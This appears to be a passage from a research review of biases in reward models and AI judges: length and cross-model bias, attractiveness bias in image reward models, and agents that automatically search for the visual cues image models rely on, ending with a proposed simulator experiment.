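Length may also explain much of the effect. On a second set of comparisons, rewriting the answers raised one judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it also made the answers longer. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to about the length of the originals, the error rate fell to 27.9%. Another judge's error rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7% after rewriting and fell to 36.1% after cutting. They conclude that length is not the main cause, since some of the increase remained. But most of it disappeared, either because length was responsible or because cutting the answers removed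 the text that caused the bias.

Their evidence that biases carry over between models matters more for choosing a judge. They rewrote comparisons using ten biases found in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and kept those that a larger model got wrong in both orders. People then removed the pairs whose two answers agreed. On the remaining 1,178 pairs, GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time, while the best of five strong models was wrong 20.4% of the time. These results suggest that a judge from a different developer may share a reward model's bias. The rates don't indicate how often judges err in ordinary use, because the researchers selected difficult cases.

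Human judges can share a reward model's preference for attractive faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces that were supposedly all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even when told to judge image quality, people tended to rank the real faces they found more attractive above the others. Reward models trained on such rankings may inherit the preference.

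### Searching images instead of text

Searching for visual shortcuts requires a way to propose features (such as brightness, colour, texture and layout), an editor that can change one feature without changing the others, and a measure of the model's response. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search for image recognition. A language-model agent proposes a feature, generates or edits images to test it, and draws a conclusion. It then predicts which new images will score high or low, and starts again if the predictions are wrong. For example, the agent found that CLIP, a widely used image model, relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers.

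Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 recognition systems with planted cues, such as a bird detector that responds fully only to birds on a beach. The agent did less well when the cue was unexpected, for example when an apron detector responded more strongly to men. They suggest that the agent's own assumptions narrow what it looks for. On ten further systems with two cues each, it found both cues in four of the five that required both, but in only one of the five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Saliency maps can also miss one of two features when either is enough.

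Studies of image-based rewards come close to such a search, but they choose the features in advance. Mannering and colleagues edited faces along a fixed list of 40 attributes and scored the results with five models trained on human preferences. In four of them, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) reports that two such models, HPSv2 and PickScore, have biases in brightness, composition and colour, and that PickScore prefers dim lighting. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) then examined 1,000 training comparisons for each model to find the source of these biases. Preferred and rejected images differed substantially on all three attributes in HPSv2's data, but only marginally in PickScore's. A search of the data alone could therefore have missed PickScore's biases.

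Among methods for models that act, *Visual Persuasion* (2026) comes closest to searching for unnamed shortcuts. It repeatedly edits images to make vision-language models more likely to choose them, then automatically names the visual themes behind the successful edits. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) automates changes to lighting, backgrounds and distractors for robot policies, but people choose which factors to vary. *PerturBot* (2026) also tests types of cue chosen in advance, comparing edits that should leave a robot's action unchanged with edits that should change it by a known amount. None of these methods searches for unnamed cues used by an agent that learned from rendered images through reinforcement learning, or by a robot's reward model.

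It would be convenient to try this with simulated users. A program can change the luminance, texture, shine or camera angle of a simulated scene exactly, without an image editor. No judge is needed, because the simulator measures whether the fingertip reaches the target. Ten settings with one alternative value each give 56 scenes, made up of the original, 10 with one change and 45 with two. At 20 trials per scene, that is 1,120 trials per agent. The program could search over numbers rather than descriptions, so it could find cues that nobody has named.

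A failure would count against the agent only if the task were still possible in the altered scene, which the experimenters could check by training a new agent on that scene. To measure the search's recall, they could train other agents with a planted cue, such as a target that is always shinier than the distractor, and count how often the search finds the cue.
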